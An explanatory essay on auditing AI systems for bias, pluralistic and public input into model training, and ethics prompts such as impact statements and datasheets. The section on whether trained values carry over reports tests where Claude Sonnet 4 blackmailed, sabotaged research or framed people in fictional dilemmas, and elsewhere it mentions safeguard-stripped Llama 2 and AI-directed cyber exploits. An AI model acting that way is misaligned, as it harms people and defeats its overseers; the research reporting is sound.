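Kairos offers a small comparison between reflection and outside pressure. Its founder responded publicly to the first audit and spoke of a personal connection to the issue as a minority founder in the industry, but the company's software still misclassified 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women. This is only one company, and good intentions may need longer to take effect, but awareness had clearly not produced an adequate product. A published error rate gives managers a further reason to act, because customers and competitors can see it. Reflection also matters before an audit, since someone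 first has to suspect that a good average hides poor results for one group.

Members of the public, too, can recognise bias in a system without making it a priority for designers. *Beyond Bias Detection* found this gap among 110 people who assessed 13 government decision systems.

### Repairs limited to the audited task

Later evidence suggests that companies fix what auditors have tested. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which both had faced public audits. Both had released new versions after the audit results came out. Amazon's result strengthens the case that audits work, because the first audit did not include the company. The findings also suggest that an audit may do little for tasks it leaves out.

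Face matching software decides whether two photographs show the same person. The American standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A false match can make an innocent person a suspect, so it matters more than a wrong guess about gender.

If companies mainly fix what auditors measure, the choice of audits also determines who benefits. *Empire Amplifier* argues that the improvements are probably concentrated in the West because most audits are. A Kyrgyz family gains nothing from a more accurate gender classifier, and YouTube has little reason to look for a problem that few people outside Central Asia have heard of.

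Fixing a system can also harm other people. To address the faults in its facial analysis, IBM built a more varied dataset from Flickr photographs without the users' consent. Community-owned projects such as Te Hiku's try to prevent people's data from being taken this way.

Sometimes a company removes the feature instead. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how outside researchers and Twitter's staff both found that the software that cropped pictures for previews favoured white faces. These findings led Twitter to stop using it for most previews, which was a simple remedy because users could see the whole picture instead.

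Facial recognition was harder to give up because police forces were paying for it. In June 2020, during mass protests over racism in the United States, IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law governed the technology. Campaigners had been citing *Gender Shades* for two years by then, but it took the protests to make all three companies act in the same month.

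## Public and plural values in model training

Auditors examine a system after its developers have decided how it should behave. Chatbot developers make much of that decision late in training, when they teach a language model which answers people prefer. Some researchers have tried to involve the public at this stage, while decolonial writers doubt that a single set of values can serve everyone.

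### How preferences become a score

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. This makes it fluent, but it will continue an insult as readily as a helpful answer. A common remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid raters compare two answers to the same question and choose one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score, r. Many reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

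P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that raters will choose each answer half the time. If answer a scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose a 73 per cent of the time. The developers adjust the scores to fit the raters' choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near ageing parents. Answer a recommends going and answer b recommends staying. In one group, with 70 per cent of the raters, people choose a 80 per cent of the time. The other 30 per cent of raters choose it 20 per cent of the time. The pooled rate is:

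0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

The formula turns 62 per cent into a lead of 0.49 for *a*. Separate scores would have put *a* ahead by 1.39 in the larger group and *b* ahead by the same amount in the smaller one. The single score ranks *a* above *b* for everyone, and it would be the same if all the raters had mildly preferred *a*, so the next stage of training receives no information about the disagreement.

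That stage can also exaggerate the lead. Developers usually discourage the model from moving far from its earlier behaviour with a penalty weighted by β. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at first, the best balance of score and penalty makes the odds of the majority's answer exp(0.49/β) to 1. With β at 0.1, that is about 134 to 1, so the model would recommend staying in less than 1 per cent of its answers, although raters chose it 38 per cent of the time.

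*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that this averaging is often called democratic even though it smooths over legitimate differences. As with an average error rate, a small group has little influence on the result. The paper accepts that developers could combine feedback in ways that preserve disagreement, but argues that commercial products reward a single consistent style of answer.

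### Ways to keep the disagreement

Developers could train a separate reward model for each group. This would preserve both opinions about the job abroad, but someone would still have to decide which score applies to which user. If the developers averaged the two scores by group size, a would win again.

They could also have the model report the disagreement. Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems respond to several legitimate points of view. Researchers distinguish three versions, which *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists as Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. An Overton answer would set out the reasonable cases for going and for staying. A steerable model would give advice from the point of view the user requested. A distributional model would match the population and recommend going in 62 per cent of conversations, which would reflect the split among raters but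 leave each user's advice to chance.

These methods work better for conversation than for action. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* points out that AI agents do more than answer isolated prompts. An agent that replies to the employer on the user's behalf has to either accept or decline the job.

The choice of categories can also exclude people. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) warns that pluralistic methods may force different ways of understanding the world into fixed technical categories. If a survey asks people to rate a dam by its effects on water supply and jobs, someone who regards the river as an ancestor can give it a low rating but can't object to the question. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) raises a similar problem with measuring whether a chatbot changes its mind for good reasons or merely gives in to the user. The paper predicts that if only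 machine learning researchers and philosophers write the scoring rules, a model that defers to an Indigenous tradition will lose marks for giving in. Researchers could test this prediction by having people from that tradition score the same conversations.

The remaining option is a local model. Jacaranda Health, which runs a maternal health service in East Africa, trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 322 million tokens (words or parts of words) of Kiswahili, then taught it to answer questions about health and farming. It could do this because Meta lets people download the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that open weights are part of what makes it possible to adapt models to particular communities.

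### Varshney's case against universal values

*Decolonial AI Alignment*, by Kush Varshney of IBM (2023), is the fullest decolonial criticism of preference training, and it uses Jacaranda's model as an example. Varshney argues that earlier decolonial work covered labour, data and surveillance but missed moral absolutism, the belief that one set of values is right everywhere. Companies train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Hardly anyone objects to these words, but the companies decide who should be helped and what counts as harm.

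He makes three charges. Companies that keep their weights private prevent communities from replacing the values they were given. They start from Western moral philosophy, which mostly looks for universal rules. They also express values as explicit instructions, although many societies teach right and wrong through stories, sculpture or dance. He therefore sets four requirements:

1. Application developers can adjust the model to their users' values and local regulations.
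2. Values come from the communities where the model will operate.
3. People can express values in forms other than commands.
4. The process is cheap enough for those communities to use.

Varshney finds a model for this in Hindu thought, which distinguishes duties common to everyone from *viśeṣa-dharma*, duties that depend on context. A doctor may believe in telling the truth and still lie to a patient to spare them a shock.

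In training, he would replace one set of values with a library of LoRA add-ons. A LoRA leaves the original weights W alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a typical inner dimension of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. Communities would make add-ons from their own stories and principles, and a bandit algorithm would choose which ones to apply in each conversation.

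Varshney presents this as a design, with no trained model or test results. He says that he and colleagues are still implementing it, and that researchers had tried the bandit component in earlier alignment work but not with large language models. He leaves open how to turn a dance or an epic poem into training data. Jacaranda's model meets some of his requirements. He describes its language and subject matter but does not report whether its values differ from Llama's.

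A serious problem with the proposal is that anyone who can adjust a model's values can also remove its safeguards. Varshney links to a version of Llama 2 whose safeguards someone had removed, but he calls worries about this paternalistic and cites an argument that open models add negligible risk. This position was easier to defend when he wrote. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have since directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, despite their developers' safety training.

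Universal rules can also protect people from local customs. Varshney defines *viśeṣa-dharma* partly by a person's station, and people use duties that depend on station to justify caste. He acknowledges that Dalits are oppressed and that Hindu nationalists use decolonial arguments, and answers that people can separate Hinduism from caste. A Dalit user might still prefer a fixed rule against discrimination to an add-on written by a local majority.

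### Collective Constitutional AI

The main experiment in public values kept a single set of values but changed who wrote it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a joint project of the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The project used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against a set of written principles, called a constitution, and developers use those judgements for training in place of some human ratings.

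The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match for race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any, and the group cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

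Participants contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training couldn't satisfy, which left 275. They then sorted participants into opinion groups according to their votes. This produced two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. They ranked each statement s by its group-aware consensus, the product of the agreement rates in each group g:

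GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s)

The score multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement, so a statement that 90 per cent of each group agrees with scores 0.81. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.665, even though about 86 per cent of all participants agree. The researchers kept the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so the second statement would have failed. Multiplying the rates gives the smaller group considerable power to block a statement, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

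Only groups large enough for the software to detect have that power. A people making up 1 per cent of the population would supply about ten participants. If the software put all ten in the smaller opinion group and they all rejected a statement, they would lower the statement's agreement rate in that group by less than three percentage points.

The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on this Public constitution and another on Anthropic's Standard one, with the same earlier training, human feedback, settings and random seeds. The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts. The Public one emphasised objectivity and access for people with disabilities more, and tended to describe good behaviour rather than prohibit bad behaviour.

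| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

Public input therefore caused no measurable loss of ability. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on a stereotype when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer. The largest improvement was on disability, which fits the new constitution's emphasis. The models' safety ratings also differed by 22 Elo points, which means that raters preferred one model about 53 per cent of the time. It is unclear which model did better, because the paper calls this score harmlessness in the text and harmfulness in the table.

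When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. On political survey questions, the Public model declined to answer more often than the Standard model, and its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group.

This is good evidence that a public process can change a finished system, but weaker evidence that public participation reduced the bias. The two constitutions also differed in tone and repetition, and Anthropic's staff might have got the same result by writing a positive list that mentioned disability. Training a third model on such a list would have tested this. Training each model several times would have shown how much the bias scores vary by chance.

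Huang and colleagues didn't directly measure whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle in its constitution. Participants also had no say over whether a company would use the model, a limit that critics of participation-washing would recognise.

All the participants were American, so the experiment leaves the decolonial question mostly untested. Kenyans or Indians might have chosen other principles. Disagreement scores were modest, but the participants shared a language, a government and much of their news, and a group drawn from several countries might have agreed on much less. BBQ was also written around American stereotypes, and none of its nine categories covers caste. Huang and colleagues recommend repeating the process in other countries, with language and presentation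 adapted to local culture and more explanation for people who have little experience of AI.

### Pluriversal objections to consensus

In 2026, several writers argued that a wider sample wouldn't solve the problem. They use the word "pluriversal", from Latin American decolonial theory, for a world that contains many worlds instead of one universal order. Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez (2026), in *(T, I, N, F) Neutrosophic Weak and Strong Paraconsistency*, call Collective Constitutional AI the most transparent example of a process that erases whatever people don't agree on. If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other support a statement, its consensus score is only 0.16, and the model's training includes no sign that anyone cared about it.

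They would change the reward itself. Each community i would give an answer a three separate numbers between 0 and 1, for support (T), opposition (F) and uncertainty (I). These don't have to add up to 1, so strong support and strong opposition can stand side by side. The system may use an answer only if this value is at least zero:

σ(a) = minᵢ [Tᵢ(a) − Fᵢ(a) − Ωᵢ · Iᵢ(a)]

Here Ωᵢ is how much community i dislikes uncertainty. In the example of the job abroad, suppose the larger group scores "go" at 0.8 for support and 0.2 for opposition, the smaller group does the reverse, and neither is uncertain. The value for "go" is −0.6, the smaller group's result. "Stay" also gets −0.6, because the larger group rejects it. An answer that explains both choices might get 0.6 for support and 0.3 for opposition from one group, 0.5 and 0.4 from the other, and pass with a value of 0.1. If nothing passes,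 the system refers the question to a person and names the community that objected.

A veto would let a small people block an insulting answer, but it would also let an upper-caste group block advice in favour of marrying across caste lines. Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez admit that there is no neutral way to divide people into communities, and that nobody has measured the cost of referring many questions to humans.

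They haven't trained a model with this reward. Their evidence comes from prompting existing models from six families to rate support and opposition separately. The models often rated both high on ethical conflicts, and almost never did so on statements that are true by definition. But when three models judged the same answers, how often they found a strong conflict varied about threefold. A company that used a model as judge would therefore affect how much disagreement it found by its choice of model, perhaps without realising it.

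Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, object to treating "Indigenous communities" or "Global South users" as groups with fixed preferences. A well-paid programmer and a content moderator in insecure work may live in the same country but experience AI very differently. They would give more authority to people exposed to AI's harms, and consider people's working conditions and dependence on platforms before their demographic category. Instead of averaging preferences, they would build on solidarity among people who share a risk.

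This would presumably change who rates answers and who can contest the results. A company might, for example, recruit both a sample of the national population and the moderators who read violent text. But Zhang and Lu offer a critical perspective more than a design, and they have implemented nothing. They also don't explain how to compare different kinds of exposure, such as a moderator's distress and the wrongful refusal of a benefit claim.

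### Whether trained values carry over

Even if a community agrees on its values, a model trained on them may follow them only in situations like its training examples. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of extra training.

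| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good choices | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good choices and ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% or less |

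The advice conversations looked least like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. Having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution was the crucial step in preparing the advice data. Without it, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent.

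These results suggest that organisers of public consultations could ask participants why they support a principle and what they would do in a hard case, then use the answers in training. Polis collects short statements and votes but not people's reasons, which seem to help values carry over.

Some evidence also supports Varshney's preference for stories. Adding about 12,000 stories about AI characters with sound judgement and good mental health to the training data cut misconduct by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, although many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. A language model wrote these stories to express Anthropic's values, so the experiment shows that stories can teach values, but not whether a community's own epics would work.

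Two other findings are less encouraging for local add-ons. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so a clinic that renames its assistant might lose some of the benefit of the original safety training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found that two models with identical final training can adopt different values if they were trained earlier on different documents about intended behaviour. A community that controls only the cheap final stage might therefore get different results from the same examples on two companies' models.

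Colleagues at Anthropic are more pessimistic. According to Lindsey, alignment training often generalises poorly, and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, because Lindsey gives a research team's overall judgement, while Kutasov and colleagues report particular successes on a limited set of tests. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to tell from a model's words whether it has absorbed a value.

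Other recent successes also concern faults that are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on tests the agents hadn't trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each problem already had a public benchmark. The harms a particular community cares about usually have no such benchmark, as Varshney acknowledges, so its members would have to write the test as well as the values.

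Almost everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't blackmail people, so none of this shows how well contested or local values carry over. Researchers could start testing that with the two models from the American experiment. Under the Public constitution, answers should be accessible, so they could give both models a task that doesn't mention disability, such as building a booking form for a clinic, and check whether a blind patient can use each form.

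## Impact statements, datasheets and guided questions

A public consultation changes who decides what a model should value. A much cheaper approach leaves the decision with the developers and asks them to write an impact statement, fill in a datasheet or answer guided questions, in the hope that they will notice what they are deciding. How much they can still change depends largely on when they do this.

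| Prompt | When it usually arrives | What the team can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statement | With the finished paper | The wording, the release of code or data, the next project |
| Datasheet for a dataset | When the team shares the data | How other people use the data |
| Model card for a trained model | At release | Who uses the model, and for what |
| Questions during the work | While the team chooses a target, data or method | Almost anything |

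### The NeurIPS experiment of 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that this didn't apply to them. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and the organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of it, although reviewers could separately flag papers for ethical concerns.

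*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Their average length was 169 words. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, including 25 per cent of theory papers and 1 per cent of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Three-quarters of theory papers therefore included a statement even though their authors were allowed to omit it.

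Ashurst and colleagues gauged the tone of the statements by counting synonyms for "positive", which appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and for "negative", which appeared 3.6 times. They call this a crude proxy, since an author can make a positive claim, such as that a method could help hospitals, without using any of these words. In their counts, "surveillance" occurred only 79 times, so at most 4 per cent of the statements used it. That looks low beside the number of computer vision papers that surveillance patents cite, even though many of the papers had nothing to do with cameras.

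Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 randomly ordered statements closely. Efficiency came up in 30 per cent, bias or fairness in 24 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent, the environment in 10 per cent and work or jobs in 6 per cent. Authors often presented efficiency as good in itself without saying who would benefit. Some listed only benefits, while others described benefits at length and ended with a brief warning, for instance that any method of this kind might have military uses.

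This was still a big change from earlier papers. Birhane and colleagues had found that only two of 100 influential papers mentioned possible harm. The comparison is rough because the two studies classified texts differently. Even so, a requirement evidently makes authors write about a subject they would otherwise leave out, though it is harder to tell whether it makes them think about that subject.

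*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey of 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper. Most submitters spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement, and 84 per cent wrote it without help from outside the team. More than 75 per cent believed that reviewers had ignored it. One respondent called it a "bureaucratic constraint", and another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about the impact of their work. The survey circulated through social media and mailing lists, so it may have attracted people with strong views on either side.

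Nanayakkara and colleagues infer from the statements' wording that most authors wrote them near the end of a project, partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement when much of the work was well advanced. An author who discovered a serious harm at that point could add a warning or withdraw the paper, but had already finished the experiments. Nanayakkara and colleagues couldn't tell whether writing a statement influenced anyone's next project.

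The requirement also didn't oblige authors to talk to anyone their work might affect. Of the 1,898 papers, 67 per cent had an author at a North American institution and only three had an author at an African one. A statement about consequences for people in Kenya would almost certainly have been a guess by someone elsewhere.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" This wording is better in one respect, because an author can't answer it with a list of benefits. Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page, which authors could fill with more results. In 2026, the checklist still included a question about social impact.

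### Datasheets and model cards

A datasheet is a form on which a dataset's makers record why they created it, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses they advise against. The idea comes from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet describing their characteristics. A model card is a similar document for a trained model. A datasheet for the care-management algorithm's training records could have stated that the dollar figures measured the care that patients had received, and an engineer who read that might have wondered about patients who had received too little.

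The form could prompt reflection in both the person who fills it in and the person who reads it. Karen Boyd studied readers. *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) defines ethical sensitivity as engineers' tendency to notice, analyse and act on the aspects of their work that affect society. In an experiment published in 2021, 23 machine learning engineers thought aloud while working with a dataset that Boyd had chosen for its ethical problems, and 11 of them had a datasheet for it. Those 11 consulted the datasheet and raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12.

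This is good evidence that datasheets affect awareness, because the study had a comparison group and gave engineers a realistic task. The groups were too small to establish whether a datasheet changes what engineers do with the data. An engineer working alone on a deadline may also be less likely to open a datasheet than one sitting with a researcher.

The results for people who write datasheets are less encouraging. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, researchers asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer datasheet questions about their data. The practitioners generally didn't connect the questions with the ethical concerns behind them, and had trouble working out what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know. They wanted as much automation as possible. Automation would probably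 produce more datasheets, which would help readers, but it would also take away the writer's opportunity to reflect.

### A code of ethics with no measurable effect

Professional codes are an older way of prompting reflection. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading computing society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios. They told some participants to consider the code and compared their answers with those of a control group. NC State (2018), the researchers' university, quotes Murphy-Hill as saying they "were unable to find any effect" on decisions.

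Boyd's datasheet had an effect and the ACM code didn't, even though McNamara and colleagues had seven times as many participants. One likely reason is that a code states general duties, whereas a datasheet describes the data in front of the engineer. The studies also measured different outcomes. Boyd recorded what engineers noticed. McNamara and colleagues' participants read scenarios about ethical dilemmas, so they already knew there was something to notice. Their experiment therefore tested whether the code changes people's choices, which is harder than changing what they notice.

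It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarises software research, highlights a side result in which participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. The sample was very small, and people who follow such news may already be more cautious, but the result suggests that a specific case can influence people more than a principle does.

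### Stories for reluctant practitioners

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested stories directly. They first spent about 22 hours observing meetings and work at a technology organisation whose governance team had prepared templates, workflows and training. One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness. A developer said she would use the assessment forms only if she had to, and another team completed them afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

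Nahar and colleagues suspected that practitioners had heard the standard examples, such as biased hiring software, too often to connect them with their own work. They built a system that uses a language model to write "sticky stories", which are invented accounts of surprising and severe harm caused by the practitioner's own product. In one, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The software gives low priority to a lift that only one disabled employee uses, and he is trapped in it for hours.

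In the experiment, 29 practitioners looked for possible harms in their own projects. Everyone did one task without stories. For a second task, the researchers randomly gave them either sticky stories or ordinary ones of similar length that a language model had written from a simple prompt.

| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the task without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
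| Minutes on the task with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| New categories of harm found with stories | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on code generation, had dismissed responsible AI as irrelevant to the field and listed no harms in the first task. The participant found the stories implausible, but after reading them accepted that the model might serve programmers badly if their code wasn't in English.

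The extra minutes include time spent reading, and one participant read five stories, so the number of harm categories people named is a better measure. The difference there is large. However, Nahar and colleagues did not assess how likely each kind of harm was, and some of the sticky stories were overly dramatic. A team could spend its time guarding against a vivid accident and overlook a dull problem such as a badly chosen proxy.

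Two months later, Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. All six from the sticky-story group described changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. None of the three from the other group described a specific change. This is a rare attempt to check whether reflection affects plans and systems. However, people who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and nobody inspected their products.

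### Questions while the work is under way

Socio-technical integration research, which Erik Fisher developed, relies on a person instead of a document. A scholar from the social sciences or humanities joins a laboratory and regularly talks with researchers about decisions they are still making. The scholar asks what they have to decide, what they are considering, what alternatives they have and what might follow from each.

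*Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* applies the method to COVID-19 research and explains how Fisher's framework describes change. At first, assumptions about society influence the work unnoticed. The researcher then becomes aware of an assumption and may finally change the work deliberately.

A team predicting missed clinic appointments might begin with attendance records simply because the clinic has them. When a visiting scholar asks about alternatives, an engineer realises that nobody has asked why patients stay away. That realisation is a change in awareness, and if the team then surveys patients before choosing what to predict, it has also changed its research plan.

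The visitor's questions are the best timed of the prompts, because the team can still act on its answers. The visitor can also record what the researchers intended before and after a conversation, which a form completed at the end can't do. But researchers often change their plans anyway, so showing that the questions caused a change would require a comparison with a similar laboratory that had no visitor. The method also requires weeks of a trained person's time.

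A written questionnaire takes less effort. In *REFLECTing SPERET* (Hindennach, Elfares and colleagues, 2025), 20 eye-tracking researchers at workshops on privacy and ethics answered questions about their own projects with pen and paper. The questions included "Who haven't you thought of yet?" and one about which data the project produced but didn't need. A researcher who identified unneeded data could stop recording some of it the same day. Most of the concern was about privacy, which isn't surprising given the workshops' topic. There was no comparison group, and the answers are evidence only of awareness.

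Both methods depend on people recognising their assumptions when asked. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 machine learning practitioners, with no comparison group, for *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*. They found that practitioners mostly looked for assumptions after something had gone wrong or looked odd. A technical lead described building a model, getting suspiciously good results, and only then checking whether the data had given away the answer. Some teams kept lists of their assumptions and who was responsible for each, but seldom recorded why they had made them.

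Waiting for a surprise works well for technical errors, which tend to produce strange scores. It would have missed the care-management algorithm's badly chosen target, because the scores did not look odd. Mothilal and colleagues suggest treating each assumption as a premise in an argument and asking what conclusion it supports. "Past spending is a reasonable measure" sounds harmless on a list, but it is much easier to challenge when followed by the conclusion "so patients who cost less need less care". This is a more practical version of Agre's self-examination, although Mothilal and colleagues have yet to test whether teams that use it find more problems.

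### Restating a user's complaint

In *PerspectiveCoach*, Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman (2026) used a chatbot to do the questioning. The 18 participants were front-end developers, nine men and nine women, from Britain, the United States, Australia and Canada. Each read a real post about the online harassment of Muslim women during Eid, the festival at the end of Ramadan, and then tried to restate the writer's experience over five rounds while the chatbot commented. The developers' average ratings of the tool were between 4.58 and 4.74 out of 5 on measures such as how well it helped them reflect and consider other perspectives.

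Olson and colleagues had no control group, so they compared the developers with four pairs of people from a software research group, who restated each other's bad experiences with technology. On the first attempt, the pairs stayed closer to the original in both wording and meaning than the developers did. With the chatbot's help, the developers' wording moved closer to the post, but the average similarity in meaning was no higher on the last attempt than on the first, so they may have been learning to satisfy the chatbot.

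In the pairs, the person who had lived through the experience could say that the other had got it wrong, and four of the eight participants asked for changes. One of them did so even though the similarity scores were above the median on all four measures. The woman who wrote the post about Eid had no chance to correct anyone. Olson and colleagues hope the tool will encourage developers to work with marginalised users, but a busy company could easily use it instead of meeting them. The study measured awareness, mostly through the developers' own ratings, and didn't look at what they later designed.

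### What students take from ethics courses

Courses reach developers before they have a project. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire to measure what such courses achieve. They gave it to 474 computing students and professionals in the United States, then gave a revised version to another 464 and compared those who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism with those who hadn't.

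People who had taken a course were more confident that they could deal with ethical problems and that workplaces would respond to them. They were also slightly more likely to believe that technology can solve any problem, for example that the right techniques can always correct a biased dataset. They didn't value the views of marginalised groups significantly more than people who hadn't taken a course. For decolonial writers this is close to the wrong result, because those who had taken a course were more confident but not clearly more willing to listen.

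The data are all self-reported, and they can't show that courses cause any of this, because confident students may be more likely to choose those courses. Padiyath and colleagues also found that people who felt more capable were more likely to report having acted on an ethical problem at work, though acting may have given them confidence.

In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 science and engineering undergraduates before and after a session on ethics. In groups of three, the students discussed a fictional memory-recording contact lens with AI agents that argued from different ethical positions. The students' ratings of their own ethical sensitivity rose. But they answered the second survey straight after an hour of talking about ethics, when almost anyone would agree more strongly with a statement like "I am aware that product design can unintentionally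 disadvantage certain groups".

### Box-ticking and slow habits

Critics say exercises like these turn into box-ticking. The evidence is fairly strong where people fill in the form late and nothing depends on their answers. Most NeurIPS authors in the survey spent less than two hours on their statements, and the team observed by Nahar and colleagues filled in its templates after the work was done.

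Ashurst and colleagues reply that one year was too short a trial, because authors had little guidance and few examples, and good practice takes time to develop. This is reasonable, since NeurIPS withdrew the requirement after its first attempt. But more time could also make the statements worse. One of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents predicted that they would become a formality precisely because authors could consult those from previous years. When asked what would have helped most, 92 per cent of respondents in the survey chose examples, which authors can copy as easily as they can learn from them.

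Nobody has followed the same researchers for long enough to see which of these happens. The main eye-tracking conference introduced an ethics statement in 2024, and Hindennach and colleagues note that its effect on researchers' reasoning has not been studied. A company could run a better test cheaply by randomly assigning each new project's team to answer a few questions either before choosing a prediction target or just before release, then counting how many teams changed the target, the data or the product. Repeating this with the same teams over several years would show whether they began to ask the questions unprompted.

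Box-ticking is a less serious objection to datasheets than to impact statements. An insincere paragraph about society is useless, but if a bored engineer correctly records that a dataset contains no uninsured patients, the next team can still use that fact.

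## Ethics review tied to funding or publication

NeurIPS authors faced no penalty for writing a careless impact statement in 2020. Some funders and conferences go further and withhold money or acceptance until researchers have addressed an ethical concern. This gives even indifferent researchers a reason to respond, but also a reason to write whatever will satisfy the reviewers, so the important evidence is what happens to the research afterwards.

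### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Institutional review boards (IRBs) at American universities protect people who take part in research. Under federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results, and many decline to review AI projects that involve no human subjects. Stanford University created the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to fill this gap. Its first partner was the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which gives grants to researchers at the university.

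Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* asks applicants to attach a statement of about a page to their grant proposal. For each risk, they describe what could go wrong once the research leaves the laboratory, state a principle that researchers in the field should follow, and commit to a design that applies it. For instance, if the risk is that an employer could use a new sensor to watch its staff, the principle could be that the people being sensed should have control, and the commitment could be to keep all the data on their own devices. Early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to insist on the principle and the commitment.

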